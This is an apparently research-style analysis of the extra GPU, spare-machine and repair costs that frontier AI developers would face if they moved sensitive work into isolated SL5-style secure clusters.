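Even a small risk of finding no machine to rent makes a large difference to how many GPUs a tenant should own, because failing to run work costs ten times as much as renting a machine for it. A tenant that can find a rental only half the time should own nearly as many GPUs as one that can never rent. Moving to an isolated cluster would raise costs by only 5 percent for the tenant that can rent half the time, compared with 31 percent for one that can always rent.

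The result also depends on how urgent the work is. If being short one GPU-hour costs the developer only $4, for instance because an experiment can wait until the weekend, the developer loses nothing when it can no longer rent that hour for $4.

### Buying spot capacity

Spot machines are cheaper than ordinary rentals because the provider can take them back. The cloud provider UpCloud (2026) introduced spot pricing for two Nvidia GPUs, the L40S and the newer B200. The hardware is the same as in its regular service, but customers get only 30 seconds' notice before they lose it, compared with two minutes at AWS.

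In June 2026, the price tracker at gpu-cost.pages.dev listed these spot discounts from the on-demand price:

| GPU and provider | On-demand price per hour | Spot price per hour | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, AWS | $6.88 | $3.37 | 51% |
| B200, AWS | $14.24 | $2.69 | 81% |
| H100, Google | $10.98 | $4.98 | 55% |
| H200, Google | $10.85 | $5.35 | 51% |

Cast AI gives a higher range of 60 to 91 percent for spot discounts, but warns that spot H200s are hard to get on all the major clouds, which limits how useful the discount is.

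Precise interruption rates for GPUs are hard to find. AWS sorts its spot machines into tiers by how often it takes them back, and GPU machines fall into the highest tiers, according to *Argus* (2026). A large training job is interrupted more often than a single machine because losing any one server stops the whole job. If AWS took back each server once every 100 hours on average (an invented figure), a job on 16 servers would stop about every six hours, and a job on 128 servers about every 47 minutes.

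Training can survive interruptions if the job regularly saves a checkpoint, which contains the model's weights and the other numbers needed to continue. After an interruption, the job loads the latest checkpoint on replacement machines and repeats only the work done since then. *Argus* gives the example of a job on 16 servers with 128 GPUs that saves a checkpoint every hour. Losing one server can destroy up to an hour of work on all 128 GPUs, worth about $190 at spot prices.

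If the job on 16 servers loses half an hour of work at each interruption and needs another 15 minutes to restart, it wastes about 12 percent of its time. A 51 percent discount still cuts the cost of each useful hour by 44 percent. The job on 128 servers would usually be interrupted before its first hourly checkpoint, so it would have to save checkpoints much more often.

But checkpoints are large. *Diving into 3D Parallelism with Heterogeneous Spot Instance GPUs* (2025) puts the checkpoint of a model with 13 billion parameters at 180 gigabytes. To save it within a 30-second warning, the job would have to write six gigabytes per second, with no time to retry a failed write. Connections between training servers are typically about ten times as fast as connections to cloud storage. The paper therefore proposes that replacement machines copy what they can from servers that are still running and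 fetch only the missing parts from storage.

Reinforcement learning suits spot machines better than ordinary training does. The model makes many attempts at a task, and the developer updates the weights according to how well the attempts score. The attempts run separately, so losing one machine doesn't stop the work on the others. *RLBoost* (2025) updates the weights on reserved servers and generates the attempts on spot machines. It uses spot machines with two H100s each because small pieces of a server are generally easier to get than a whole one.

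*Spotlight* (2026) measured the benefit of saving unfinished attempts in a similar system that trains image generators. The number of spot GPUs dropped from eight to four for five seconds at a time, up to eight times in one round of training. When the system moved unfinished work to a reserved server instead of restarting it, each round took up to 4.6 percent less time. Real interruptions would usually last much longer than five seconds, so this result shows the benefit of saving the work but not the full slowdown from losing the machines.

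### Selling spot capacity

A cloud provider needs spare machines for its regular customers' peaks, and it can earn money from them between peaks by selling their time on the spot market. The shared pool of ten independent tenants in the earlier example had 12,210 GPUs, of which 2,210 were idle on average. If its owner sold 80 percent of the idle GPU-hours at $2 each, it would earn about $3,500 an hour. If owning each GPU costs $2 an hour, this would cover about 14 percent of the pool's cost.

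The provider can sell the headroom only if it can reclaim it quickly. *ModelLess* (Shi, Wu et al., 2026) studied this at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company, using a week of traffic to rarely used models on 1,100 GPUs. The study simulated lending out each model's GPUs after 60 seconds without a request. Ant Group could lend 38 percent of the total GPU time if the model could return within five seconds of its next request, but less than 8 percent if that took four minutes, as when the software reloads everything from disk.

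These figures are upper limits because the simulation assumes that borrowers always have work and can use any GPU that becomes free. The free periods are also awkward for borrowers, since half lasted about a minute or less and owners took back each GPU about 99 times a day. Still, 59 percent of the free time came in periods longer than an hour.

Shi and colleagues also ran two versions of their lending system for four hours each on a server with eight GPUs. When the owner returned, one version paused the borrower's unfinished requests and resumed them later, while the other restarted them from the beginning. Pausing let the borrower produce 22 percent more tokens for the same GPU time, and the owner's median response time barely changed.

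Better scheduling can also make spot capacity more useful to renters. *GFS* (2025) reports that combining two improvements to how a GPU cluster scheduler starts and interrupts jobs cut the completion time of spot jobs by 23.5 percent in tests.

Ant Group lends these GPUs between its own services, and it could do the same inside an isolated cluster. A public cloud usually can't use such short gaps, because they occur on GPUs that a customer is still renting.

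### Buying and selling across a security perimeter

Isolation removes two options, renting extra GPUs at peak demand and selling idle hours, which can partly replace each other. A developer that can sell idle hours can afford to own more GPUs, so it runs short less often.

If the developer can sell an idle GPU-hour for q, the own-or-rent rule becomes

own the GPU if f > (c − q)/(r − q)

The next table again uses the tenant that needs 1,000 GPUs on average. It assumes that idle GPU-hours can always be sold for $1 each, that GPUs can always be rented for $4 an hour, and that each missing GPU-hour costs $40 if the tenant can't rent.

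| What the tenant can do | GPUs to own | Average hourly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rent at the peak and sell idle hours | 1,130 | $2,330 |
| Only rent at the peak | 1,000 | $2,480 |
| Only sell idle hours | 1,590 | $2,700 |
| Neither | 1,490 | $3,240 |

A tenant that can neither rent burst capacity nor sell idle capacity pays 39 percent more. The increase is 6 percent if it can still rent and 16 percent if it can still sell, so adding the two underestimates the effect of losing both. The 39 percent figure assumes that a missing GPU-hour costs $40. At $10, the increase would be 22 percent.

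Developers would lose some of these options before they reached SL5. SL3 requires approval for each new copy of the weights, which is impractical for a spot machine that the provider may reclaim within the hour. A checkpoint contains the weights, so it needs the same protection. Spot machines would remain useful for work that involves no protected weights, such as preparing public data.

In 2026, AI developers began to trade capacity with one another on a large scale. Anthropic had been so short of machines that it made usage during peak hours count more heavily toward subscribers' limits. *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab* (Alderson, 2026) reports that xAI agreed in May to provide Anthropic with computing capacity, and that it also made a deal with Google. Alderson suspects that the planned share sale by SpaceX, which now owns xAI, was part of the motive.

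Meta has been building a cloud business to sell its excess AI computing capacity, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Meta wants to rent out its spare AI compute* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Smaller companies are reselling machines they rented. In December, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* reported that brokers had noticed AI startups quietly trying to rent out their servers. According to the brokers' accounts, summarized in *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power* (Faisal, 2026), the startups had signed long contracts when chips were scarce, and some of their machines now sat idle between training runs. One of the sellers was a well-known startup that earned tens of millions of dollars a month from its main business.

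These companies pay for their machines whether or not they use them, as an isolated developer would. They can recover some of the money because outsiders can reach their machines. If xAI's cluster were inside an SL5 Network, Anthropic could not connect to it until xAI took the machines out of the perimeter and cleared them of anything secret.

### Scarcity and long contracts

A shared cloud offers less flexibility when GPUs are scarce. AWS sells Capacity Blocks, which reserve GPUs for a fixed period. According to *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*, customers pay the reservation fee in advance, and AWS regularly updates its prices to reflect supply and demand. The blocks are a fairly dependable way to cover a planned peak, but a customer that finishes early has already paid for the unused time.

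In January 2026, AWS raised the price of Capacity Blocks by about 15 percent. A server with eight H200s went from $34.61 to $39.80 an hour in most regions, according to Techzine's *AWS increases EC2 Capacity Block prices by 15 percent*. A few months earlier, AWS had cut some on-demand and long-term prices by up to 45 percent, according to ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices*, but had excluded Capacity Blocks. Customers may have been willing to pay more for a guaranteed machine than for the chance of finding one.

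The price increase alone would hardly change what a developer should do. If the rental price in the earlier example rose by 15 percent, from $4 to $4.60, the tenant would own about 1,050 GPUs instead of 1,000, and its total cost would rise by less than 3 percent. A drop in availability from 100 to 90 percent would raise its cost by about 11 percent.

Cloud GPUs were hard to get in the spring of 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes customers competing to pay $14 an hour for a spot B200 on AWS. That was about the on-demand price listed in June, so buyers accepted the risk of interruption without getting a discount. Some providers had stopped selling single servers, and some customers were renewing H100 contracts for four years at the rates they had agreed to two or three years before.

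The shortage was most severe for the newest chips. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) tracks prices posted by 75 providers. The median on-demand price of the newest group, which includes the B200, rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. The median for the group that includes the H100 and H200 rose only from $1.35 to $1.60. The mix of providers and models changes from month to month, so part of the increase may come from new listings. A developer that can use older chips for its peaks still seems to have plenty of sellers.

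Faisal reports that by December, multi-year rental prices were falling as startups tried to resell their spare capacity. A developer that relies on this market struggles to rent more machines when many AI companies are busy at once, and struggles to sell its own at a good price when many have idle machines. The correlation problem from the pooling example therefore affects prices as well as the number of machines.

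A frontier developer with a four-year lease on most of its GPUs has already given up much of its burst capacity, but isolation could still cost it resale income. If the lease allows resale, the developer can rent out whole blocks of GPUs between training runs. In an isolated cluster, those blocks would sit idle unless the developer had other work for them.

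## How many spare machines must a single-tenant site keep?

A developer that owns enough machines for its peak demand will still have some broken on any given day. If its cluster is isolated, it has to replace them from its own stock. A cluster of 2,000 machines might need between 27 and 178 spares, depending on how often machines fail and, above all, how long repairs take.

### Why one failed machine can stop a training job

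During training, each GPU works on its own share of the data or part of the model, then exchanges results with the others before the next step. If one GPU stops responding, the others wait for it and usually can't continue without it, because the software that connects them needs a complete list of members when it starts (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026, *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*). The operator has to find a replacement, restart the job on every machine, and load the last checkpoint.

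A failure is less disruptive among machines that only run a finished model than among machines that train one. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning system that moved work from failed inference machines to healthy ones but had to restart the whole job when a training machine failed.

Large jobs stop often even if each part is reliable. *MCCL* (2026) gives the example of a cluster with 100,000 GPUs in which each network link lasts five years on average. Five years is about 43,800 hours, so with 100,000 links the first failure comes after about 26 minutes.

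A slow machine can also delay a job without stopping it, because the other machines wait for it at every step. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a Korean cluster, cites research in which 59 percent of jobs with 512 to 1,024 GPUs had a slow machine and finished 35 percent later on average. Operators have to remove slow machines for testing, so they need spares to replace those as well.

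### How often machines fail

The table converts published counts to a common rate, on the assumption that each machine has eight GPUs and that ByteDance's two jobs used all 1,200 machines throughout.

| Cluster | Machines | Events counted | Events per 1,000 machines per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3 training (2024) | 2,048 | 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days | 3.8 |
| Meta, later job on about 32,000 GPUs | about 4,000 | Interruptions | 2.3 |
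| ByteDance, three-month job | 1,200 | 143 incidents that ended in removing machines | 1.3 |
| ByteDance, one-month job | 1,200 | 80 incidents that ended in removing machines | 2.2 |
| Korean cluster with Nvidia B200s (2025) | 63 | 17 failures in 55 days | 4.9 |

The ByteDance counts (Wan, Liu and colleagues, *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, 2025) are lower partly because they leave out interruptions that engineers resolved without removing a machine. IBM's rate is similar. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM saw hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent per month, which is 0.7 to 1.7 per 1,000 per day if the percentages refer to machines. Many of those failures required vendor repairs.

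New hardware tends to fail more often. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) reports that the failure rate of Meta's training jobs on the MI350X, a recent AMD chip, fell to less than half its peak as engineers fixed problems that had appeared only at scale. The Korean cluster's B200s were also new, and its engineers had trouble with immature software. A developer that fills an isolated site with the latest chips should probably plan for a rate closer to 5 than to 2 in the first months.

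Failures per machine may also rise with the size of the job. Salpekar and colleagues report a failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs, or about 6.4 per 1,000 machines per day, which is nearly three times the rate of Meta's job on 32,000 GPUs. An earlier study, *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024), covered two Meta clusters with roughly 24,000 A100 GPUs between them. According to the summary in *SPARe* (2026), that study found that the time between failures shrank in proportion to the number of GPUs, so the rate per GPU stayed the same.

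### How much time failures cost

Jobs of moderate size lose little time. Meta's job on 32,000 GPUs spent 95 to 97 percent of its time training effectively, and ByteDance reached up to 97 percent on 9,600 GPUs. Older jobs lost much more. According to *ReviveMoE*, failures took up 56 percent of the time Meta spent training OPT-175B, a 2022 language model.

Google uses a similar measure, goodput. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports 97 percent for Gemini 1.0 and 93 percent for the larger Gemini 2.5 job, which ran across several data centers.

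The share of training time lost grows quickly with cluster size because failures come more often and each restart takes longer. At 100,000 GPUs, Meta's engineers needed about 10 minutes to restart the job, and failures came 18 minutes apart. That left about 8 minutes of training in every 18, or about 44 percent.

Salpekar and colleagues raised this to 80 percent by dividing the job among replicas, each a group of thousands of GPUs that together hold a full copy of the model. When a machine fails, its replica drops out and restarts while the others keep training. The whole job then pauses for about 3 minutes per failure instead of 10.

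*Data centers use as little as 60% of power consumed* (Cawley, 2026) reports Nvidia's claim that failures and restarts consume 10 percent of the power in data centers generally. This is somewhat higher than the share of time that Meta and Google lost in most of their jobs, though still plausible for less carefully run sites. Power and time are also different measures, since a GPU draws less power while waiting than while repeating lost work.

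A job in a shared cloud also has to stop, reconnect, and reload its checkpoint, so most of this lost time has little to do with isolation. Isolation adds to the loss if no replacement machine is ready.

### Working out the number of spares

A site needs enough spares to stand in for all the machines that are out for repair at the same time. On average, that number is

machines under repair = machines × repairs per machine per day × days per repair

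At Meta's rate of 2.3 repairs per 1,000 machines per day, a cluster of 2,000 machines needs 4.6 repairs a day. If each repair takes three days, 13.8 machines are out of service on average.

A site with only 14 spares would run short nearly half the time, because the number varies from day to day. If machines fail independently and each repair starts immediately, the number under repair follows the Poisson distribution. With an average of λ, the chance that exactly k machines are out is

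P(k) = e^(−λ) × λᵏ / k!

To cover 99.9 percent of the time, the site needs the smallest number of spares S for which P(0) + P(1) + … + P(S) is at least 0.999. In this example S is 27. (The square-root rule used earlier for pooled demand gives a similar number, about 25.)

The table shows the results for Meta's rate and for a rate of 5, which is close to the Korean cluster's. The largest cluster has about 100,000 GPUs.

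| Machines in use | Days per repair | Spares at 2.3 repairs per 1,000 machines per day | Spares at 5 per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3 | 6 (3.0%) | 10 (5.0%) |
| 200 | 14 | 16 (8.0%) | 27 (13.5%) |
| 2,000 | 3 | 27 (1.4%) | 48 (2.4%) |
| 2,000 | 14 | 91 (4.6%) | 178 (8.9%) |
| 12,500 | 3 | 116 (0.9%) | 231 (1.8%) |
| 12,500 | 14 | 466 (3.7%) | 968 (7.7%) |

Meta's rate counts interruptions rather than repairs. The true repair rate could be lower than 2.3, because hardware caused only 78 percent of the interruptions and a reboot fixes some faults. It could also be higher, because operators remove slow machines that haven't interrupted anything.

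Larger clusters need proportionally fewer spares because daily variation in failures partly cancels out across machines. At Meta's failure rate and with three-day repairs, ten separate sites with 200 machines each would need 60 spares in total, compared with 27 for one site with 2,000. A developer that splits its machines among several enclaves therefore needs more spares if each enclave must keep its own stock.

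The spares reduce utilization in two ways. In the 2,000-machine cluster with 14-day repairs, about 64 of the 91 spares are replacing broken machines at any time, and those broken machines lower availability. The other 27 or so spares are functional but idle, which lowers the allocation rate. With three-day repairs, about 14 machines are broken and 13 are idle.

Aiming for 99.9 percent is reasonable if one job needs all 2,000 machines. Each extra spare ties up one machine, but a shortage idles all 2,000, so another spare is worth having if it lowers the chance of a shortage by more than 1 in 2,000. If machines fail at Meta's rate and repairs take three days, this test justifies up to 27 spares. A job divided into replicas, as at Meta, could run with fewer spares because a missing machine would hold up only one replica.

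### Standbys for minutes and spares for days

Published spare counts are often much lower than those in the table. In tests on machines with 16 GPUs each, Wan and colleagues kept two standby machines for a job on 128 or 256 machines, three for 512, and four for 1,024. They chose these numbers to cover 99 percent of failure events.

ByteDance checks its standby machines and loads their software in advance, so they can join a job almost at once. When a job uses a standby, the system prepares another from a wider pool of machines. Four standbys are enough because they only have to cover failures during the minutes this preparation takes, while the wider pool makes up for machines that are under repair for days. An isolated site has to own the wider pool as well as the standbys.

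The Korean cluster's pool was small, with 60 machines for training and three spares. By the Poisson formula, it would have needed five spares to have enough 99.9 percent of the time if repairs took three days. In practice, fewer than three were available because operators kept suspect machines out of the large job by assigning them small tasks. Lablup warns that this could leave the training job short of machines and delay its restart.

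Spares can also run out when many machines fail together. Wan and colleagues plan for a faulty network switch that takes out 32 machines, more than the 27 spares in the example. Power faults can do the same. In the Beam project, they caused most of one group of machine failures, which the provider fixed promptly. Keeping a spare switch or power unit would usually be cheaper than keeping enough spare machines to cover such an event.

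### How large operators share their spares

By the same formula, a provider that keeps one stock of spares for 20,000 machines would need 176, assuming Meta's failure rate and three-day repairs. A customer with 2,000 of those machines accounts for about 18 of the spares. If that customer kept its own spares, it would need 27, which is about nine more, or 0.5 percent of its cluster.

If repairs also slow from three days to 14, the cluster needs another 64 spare machines. At least for a cluster of this size, slow repairs add far more spares than the loss of sharing does. A 200-machine cluster would need six spares on its own, compared with a share of about two machines in the provider's stock.

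Meta's training jobs can draw replacements from the company's private cloud. Salpekar and colleagues found that returning all of a job's GPUs to that cloud and requesting a new set could take up to five minutes. Keeping a few standbys with the job avoided most of this delay.

*AIReSim* (Pattabiraman, Patel and Lin, 2026) simulates a combination of both methods. Its working pool contains machines that are powered on and ready for a training job, and its spare pool contains machines that run other work until the training job needs them. Stopping that work to free a machine takes 20 minutes in the standard settings.

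In a simulation of a job on 4,096 machines, keeping more than a small reserve in the working pool brought little benefit. The paper recommends 32 extra machines but also gives a total of 4,160, which is 64 extra, so the right figure is between 0.8 and 1.6 percent of the job's size. The simulation assumes that most machines first undergo an automated repair of about two hours, and that those needing a technician take two more days. Repairs at a secure site might take longer.

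An isolated developer can also use its idle spares, but only for its own interruptible work. *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (2025) proposes doing this within a single reinforcement learning job. If a machine that updates the model's weights fails, the system replaces it with one that was generating attempts. The job then produces attempts a little more slowly, but no machine has to be kept idle as a spare. Both kinds of machine must be identical and in the same data center, so a developer that puts training and inference in separate enclaves could not use this method.

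### Spare racks

A spare machine can replace a failed one only if the network can connect it equally well. Google's older TPU systems needed a block of neighboring chips for each job, so a failed chip could make a whole block unusable. Since 2021, Google has connected racks of 64 chips through optical switches, which use tiny mirrors to redirect light between cables. If a rack fails, the operator can connect any free rack in its place.

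Without these switches, one bad server could easily spoil a very large job. Google's newest training system, Ironwood, has 9,216 chips attached to 2,304 servers. If each server worked 99.9 percent of the time, all of them would be working at once about 10 percent of the time. On average, two or three of the 144 racks would contain a failed server, and the switches would let a job use the other racks.

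Ironwood can run four jobs of 2,048 chips each at once and keep 16 racks as spares, according to Jouppi and colleagues. Those racks make up 11 percent of the system, but they do not have to sit idle, because Google also runs jobs small enough to fit on one rack.

Nvidia's newer systems raise a similar problem. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026) describes the GB300 NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs in 18 trays, joined by one very fast network. A spare tray in another rack is outside this network, so the operator can't simply swap it in for a failed one.

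A site with 222 of these racks has about as many GPUs as one with 2,000 older machines. If failures per GPU stay the same and repairs take three days, about 14 trays are under repair at any time, and the site still needs 27 spares to cover them 99.9 percent of the time. But if the job can use only complete racks, each spare must be a whole rack, and the reserve grows from 1.4 to 12 percent. The operator could instead plan the job around 16 trays per rack and hold two in reserve, which sets aside 11 percent of the GPUs.

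Either reserve can do useful work. A rack with one broken tray still has 68 working GPUs, which a cloud provider could rent to customers with smaller jobs. An isolated developer could use them for its own experiments if it has enough small jobs that are allowed to run in that enclave.

### Repairs behind a security perimeter

Because repair time has such a large effect, restrictions on who may physically handle a machine can matter more than restrictions on who may use it. The next table lists the SL5 draft's requirements alongside their probable effects on repairs. The effects are inferences, since Thiergart and colleagues give no repair times.

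| Step | What the SL5 draft requires | Probable effect |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the machine | At least two people with the highest clearance are present; they escort everyone else, including vendors, and log all activity | Repairs wait when too few cleared staff are on duty |
| Finding the fault | No outside network connections, wireless devices or video calls in the secure area | The vendor's engineers can't help remotely and may have to travel |
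| Fitting a new part | Physical inspection of critical parts before first use, for instance by X-ray or electrical tests | A long wait if the part is not already in stock |
| Returning the machine to service | AI chips in an enclave prove their identity and firmware before they exchange data | A short check, unless records or approvals are missing |
| Disposing of the old part | No rule in version 0.1 | The developer may have to destroy the part instead of returning it |

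Escorts alone would probably add hours to a repair, or perhaps a day. If they lengthened a three-day repair to four days, the cluster of 2,000 machines would need 33 spares instead of 27 at Meta's failure rate. But the Poisson formula assumes that repairs never wait for a technician. In a cluster of 12,500 machines, about 29 would need repair each day. If half of them needed two people for two hours (invented figures), repairs would take about 58 hours of cleared staff time a day, and a developer that hired too few people would soon have a backlog.

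Waiting for outside help could add much more. *SIGMA* (2025) describes an ordinary training platform with about 2,000 AI chips, where the chip supplier's servicing schedule was the main limit on repair time. The platform's operators cut their average "node recycling time" from 55.5 to 5.0 hours within six months. Testing the machines took 28.8 of those hours at the start and 4.5 at the end. A secure site could presumably speed up its own checks in a similar way, but it would have less control over when a vendor's engineer arrives.

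Administrative delays can also keep a working machine out of service. In the Korean cluster, staff replaced faulty hardware but did not renew the GPU software licenses. The repaired machines couldn't rejoin the pool, so the job could not get the 60 machines it needed and automatic restarts failed for hours. A missing signature or inspection record could have the same effect in an enclave.

Buying and inspecting parts in advance would avoid the longest waits and cost less than buying more spare machines. GPU memory and processors caused 31 percent of the interruptions in Meta's job on 32,000 GPUs. If each of these required a new GPU, and replacements took 60 days to order and inspect, a cluster with 2,000 machines would need about 117 spare GPUs to have one available 99.9 percent of the time. That is 0.7 percent of the 16,000 GPUs it uses. With that stock, a repair could take three days, without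 waiting for a new part to arrive.

If the developer had to destroy failed parts, keeping spares would cost more, because it could not return the failed parts for repair or credit. Thiergart and colleagues plan to build the full standard on Impact Level 6, a US Defense Department baseline for classified cloud systems, so later versions may require this destruction. Drives that store weights are the most obvious parts to destroy. GPU memory normally loses its contents when the power goes off, but a cautious developer might destroy failed GPUs too, since it can't easily check what a broken chip still holds.

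The 14-day repair time is a planning assumption rather than a measured figure, and it is less justified for a site that keeps parts in stock than for one that orders them after each failure.

### When the whole site goes down

Spare machines at a site don't help if the whole site loses power. *AI数据中心用电新难题* ("A New Power Problem for AI Data Centers", 董, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some AI facilities run only about 80 percent of the time. The figure comes from one unnamed person involved in data center finance, so it may describe only the worst sites. By comparison, the Polaris supercomputer was available 97.7 percent of the time in 2024.

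Training can damage a site's equipment because hundreds of thousands of GPUs start and stop together, making electricity demand jump or drop within milliseconds. Gas turbines at xAI's site in Memphis developed cracks, and operators elsewhere have had to replace batteries after weeks or months. The Star's *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centres* (2026) likewise describes batteries, generators and cooling systems that wear out far sooner than expected. A site with many unrelated jobs should have smaller swings because changes in the jobs' power demand partly cancel, as changes in their demand for machines do. A single-tenant site built around one huge training run loses that benefit too.

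A cloud customer whose site fails can try to rent machines in another region. An isolated developer needs a second secure site, and the cost depends on how many sites share the load. If any one of n equal sites may fail and the others must still carry all the work, the extra capacity is

extra capacity = 1 / (n − 1)

The developer needs twice the machines with two sites, 50 percent more with three, and 25 percent more with five. These reserves make sense for a service that has to keep running, such as a model the developer's staff and AI agents use all day. During an outage, requests could go to an enclave that is still working. Until then, the reserve machines can run less urgent jobs.

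Duplicating a training site is harder to justify. If a site were down 20 percent of the time, a developer could make up the lost output with 25 percent more machines, whereas a full duplicate would require 100 percent more. Extra machines at the same site would not protect against a fire or a months-long outage, though.

The second site would also need a recent checkpoint, which would usually have to go by courier because the enclave limits outgoing data. With weekly deliveries, the developer could lose a week of training or more when it switched sites. Many developers would probably keep a copy of the checkpoint at another secure site and wait for the first one to reopen, unless they expected the delay to cost more than a second set of machines.

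## How much would a frontier AI developer lose?

A leading AI developer that isolates its most sensitive work would lose little from no longer sharing machines with other cloud customers, because it has largely stopped doing so already. Its main loss would come from dividing its own fleet between protected work and everything else. In the main example below, this division requires 3 to 11 percent more GPUs. The figure is higher if research that now runs when customer demand is low has to move into the secure cluster, and a secure site of the wrong size could cause an even larger loss.

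### Who already has the machines to themselves

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates how much computing capacity the leading developers use, measured in the equivalent of Nvidia H100 GPUs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these median estimates for December 2025:

| Developer | H100 equivalents | Who owns most of the machines |
|---|---|---|
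| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | Cloud providers |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | Google, its parent company |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | Cloud providers |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | Meta, its parent company |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | SpaceX, its parent company |

Parent companies own the machines behind about 52 percent of this total. DeepMind and Meta's lab still share hardware with the rest of their companies. Epoch AI estimates DeepMind's share at about 1.0 million to 2.5 million, a wide range because nobody outside Google knows how it divides its fleet. If Google isolated DeepMind's protected work, that work would share less hardware with Google's cloud customers and other AI products.

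OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing, but they can rent it from a cloud provider without sharing it with the provider's other customers. Anthropic's contracts are better documented because it published a prospectus for its share sale in October 2026. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that the company spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of the year and, by the end of June, had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started.

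Some of Anthropic's newer leases belong to the Anthropic Direct program. Forlini (2026) explains in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that partners will provide the sites and power and manage the data centers, while Anthropic leases the computing capacity for five years. The facilities are dedicated to Anthropic. Epoch AI lists the largest known AI data center, at New Carlisle, under Anthropic and Amazon together.

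Anthropic also buys a lot of capacity at short notice. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes the company as saying it used $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments in the third quarter of 2026. That was about half of its $9.9 billion bill for computing and infrastructure, but it bought less than half of its capacity because short-term machines cost significantly more.

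Anthropic probably didn't rent this capacity by the hour. In the same quarter, SpaceX received $5.0 billion from an unnamed customer, which Bloomberg reported is Anthropic. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, notes that the two sums match but does not treat the match as proof. According to the paper, one of the SpaceX agreements covers capacity across two data center clusters at $1.25 billion a month. After an initial period, either side can end that agreement with 90 days' notice. If the two sums refer to the same machines, even Anthropic's short-term capacity comes mostly in large blocks that it holds for months.

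Nobody publishes the share of frontier computing that runs on clusters owned by or leased entirely to a single developer, but these contracts suggest it is well over half. On those clusters, the developer has already given up sharing computing capacity with other customers.

A developer that moves to a dedicated secure cluster can lose the option of renting more computing when demand jumps. That option was always less useful to a very large developer than to a small customer. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. To expand by a fifth for one month, OpenAI would have had to find another 2 to 3 percent of the world's supply.

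Moving to a dedicated secure cluster can also break up the pool of computing that a developer has built for itself. Forlini reports that Anthropic spent years developing software that assigns its workloads to chips from four families across several cloud providers. A security perimeter would limit which workloads that software could move.

### What each kind of work would lose

OpenAI split its computing about evenly in 2025 between research and development (R&D) and serving users, according to Epoch AI. R&D had taken a larger share in 2024. Figures from The Information, which Epoch AI relies on, imply that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion (about 60 percent) on R&D computing in 2025 and $2.7 billion (about 40 percent) on serving customers.

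Only a minority of R&D computing spending goes to the training runs that produce released models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports that those runs took 9.6 percent of R&D computing costs at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3 percent at the Chinese developer Z.ai and 22.6 percent at its competitor MiniMax. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released.

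The shares in the next table combine these estimates. They are only a rough guide because they mix companies and years and measure spending rather than machine-hours.

| Work | Share of computing | How demand varies | Can it be interrupted? | What isolation removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | 5–14% | Steady for weeks or months, then nothing | Only at the cost of stopping thousands of GPUs | Extra machines for the run; moving it to another site |
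| Experiments and other research | 39–54% | In bursts | Mostly | Immediate use of any idle GPU, if the work needs protected weights |
| Internal use of models | Not reported separately | Daily peak from staff; steadier from AI agents | Agents can often wait, staff usually can't | Sharing copies of a model with customers |
| Service to customers | 40–50% | Large daily peak | No | Lending machines to protected work at night |

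Final training runs can use a small share of a developer's annual computing but a large share of its fleet while they run. Suppose they use 10 percent of the year's computing, all within three months. They would then occupy 40 percent of the fleet during those months. With one shared fleet, the developer can run fewer experiments during training and more afterward. If the training machines were in an enclave used for nothing else, they would sit idle for nine months, wasting 30 percent of the fleet's annual capacity. The SL5 draft allows other tested programs in an enclave, so a developer would presumably fill most of that idle time.

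Experiments are the easiest work to move around, because there are many of them and most can stop and restart. They also keep their hardware less busy than a final run does. Denain and Wu attribute this to waiting between runs, failed jobs and debugging, all of which would continue in a secure cluster.

Thiergart and colleagues let each company decide which models are capable enough to need protection, and that decision determines how many experiments have to move. Fine-tuning those models (training them further for a particular purpose) and studying how they work internally have to happen in an enclave, while a test of a new training method on a small model can stay in the outer zone.

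Internal use is the hardest category to estimate. It is probably growing quickly, since Anthropic says that developers increasingly use AI systems to build the next version of those systems. Without a perimeter, an engineer's request can go to the same copies of a model that serve customers. An isolated model needs separate copies for internal users, with their own spare capacity.

The first secure sites may be unable to switch capacity between running models and training them. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes small government-backed pilots that would run finished models but not do pretraining, the long first stage of training. The pilots would also take in, on an emergency basis, models found to be critical only after training. The operator would have to keep capacity free for these emergencies or use it only for work that can be cleared immediately.

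Serving customers matters mainly because it needs fewer chips in quiet hours, which can free some for research. Separating customers from research would lose a developer this spare capacity only if it can use the capacity now, and sometimes it can't. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to the developers' models on their own platforms, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that a developer may lack the control to switch this capacity to research. A developer that sells more through its cloud partners therefore has less to lose from the separation.

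It also isn't settled which models customers would get. In the 2025 talk *Security*, Thiergart said it was an open question whether developers could keep running models at SL5 at all. RAND has since argued that they can.

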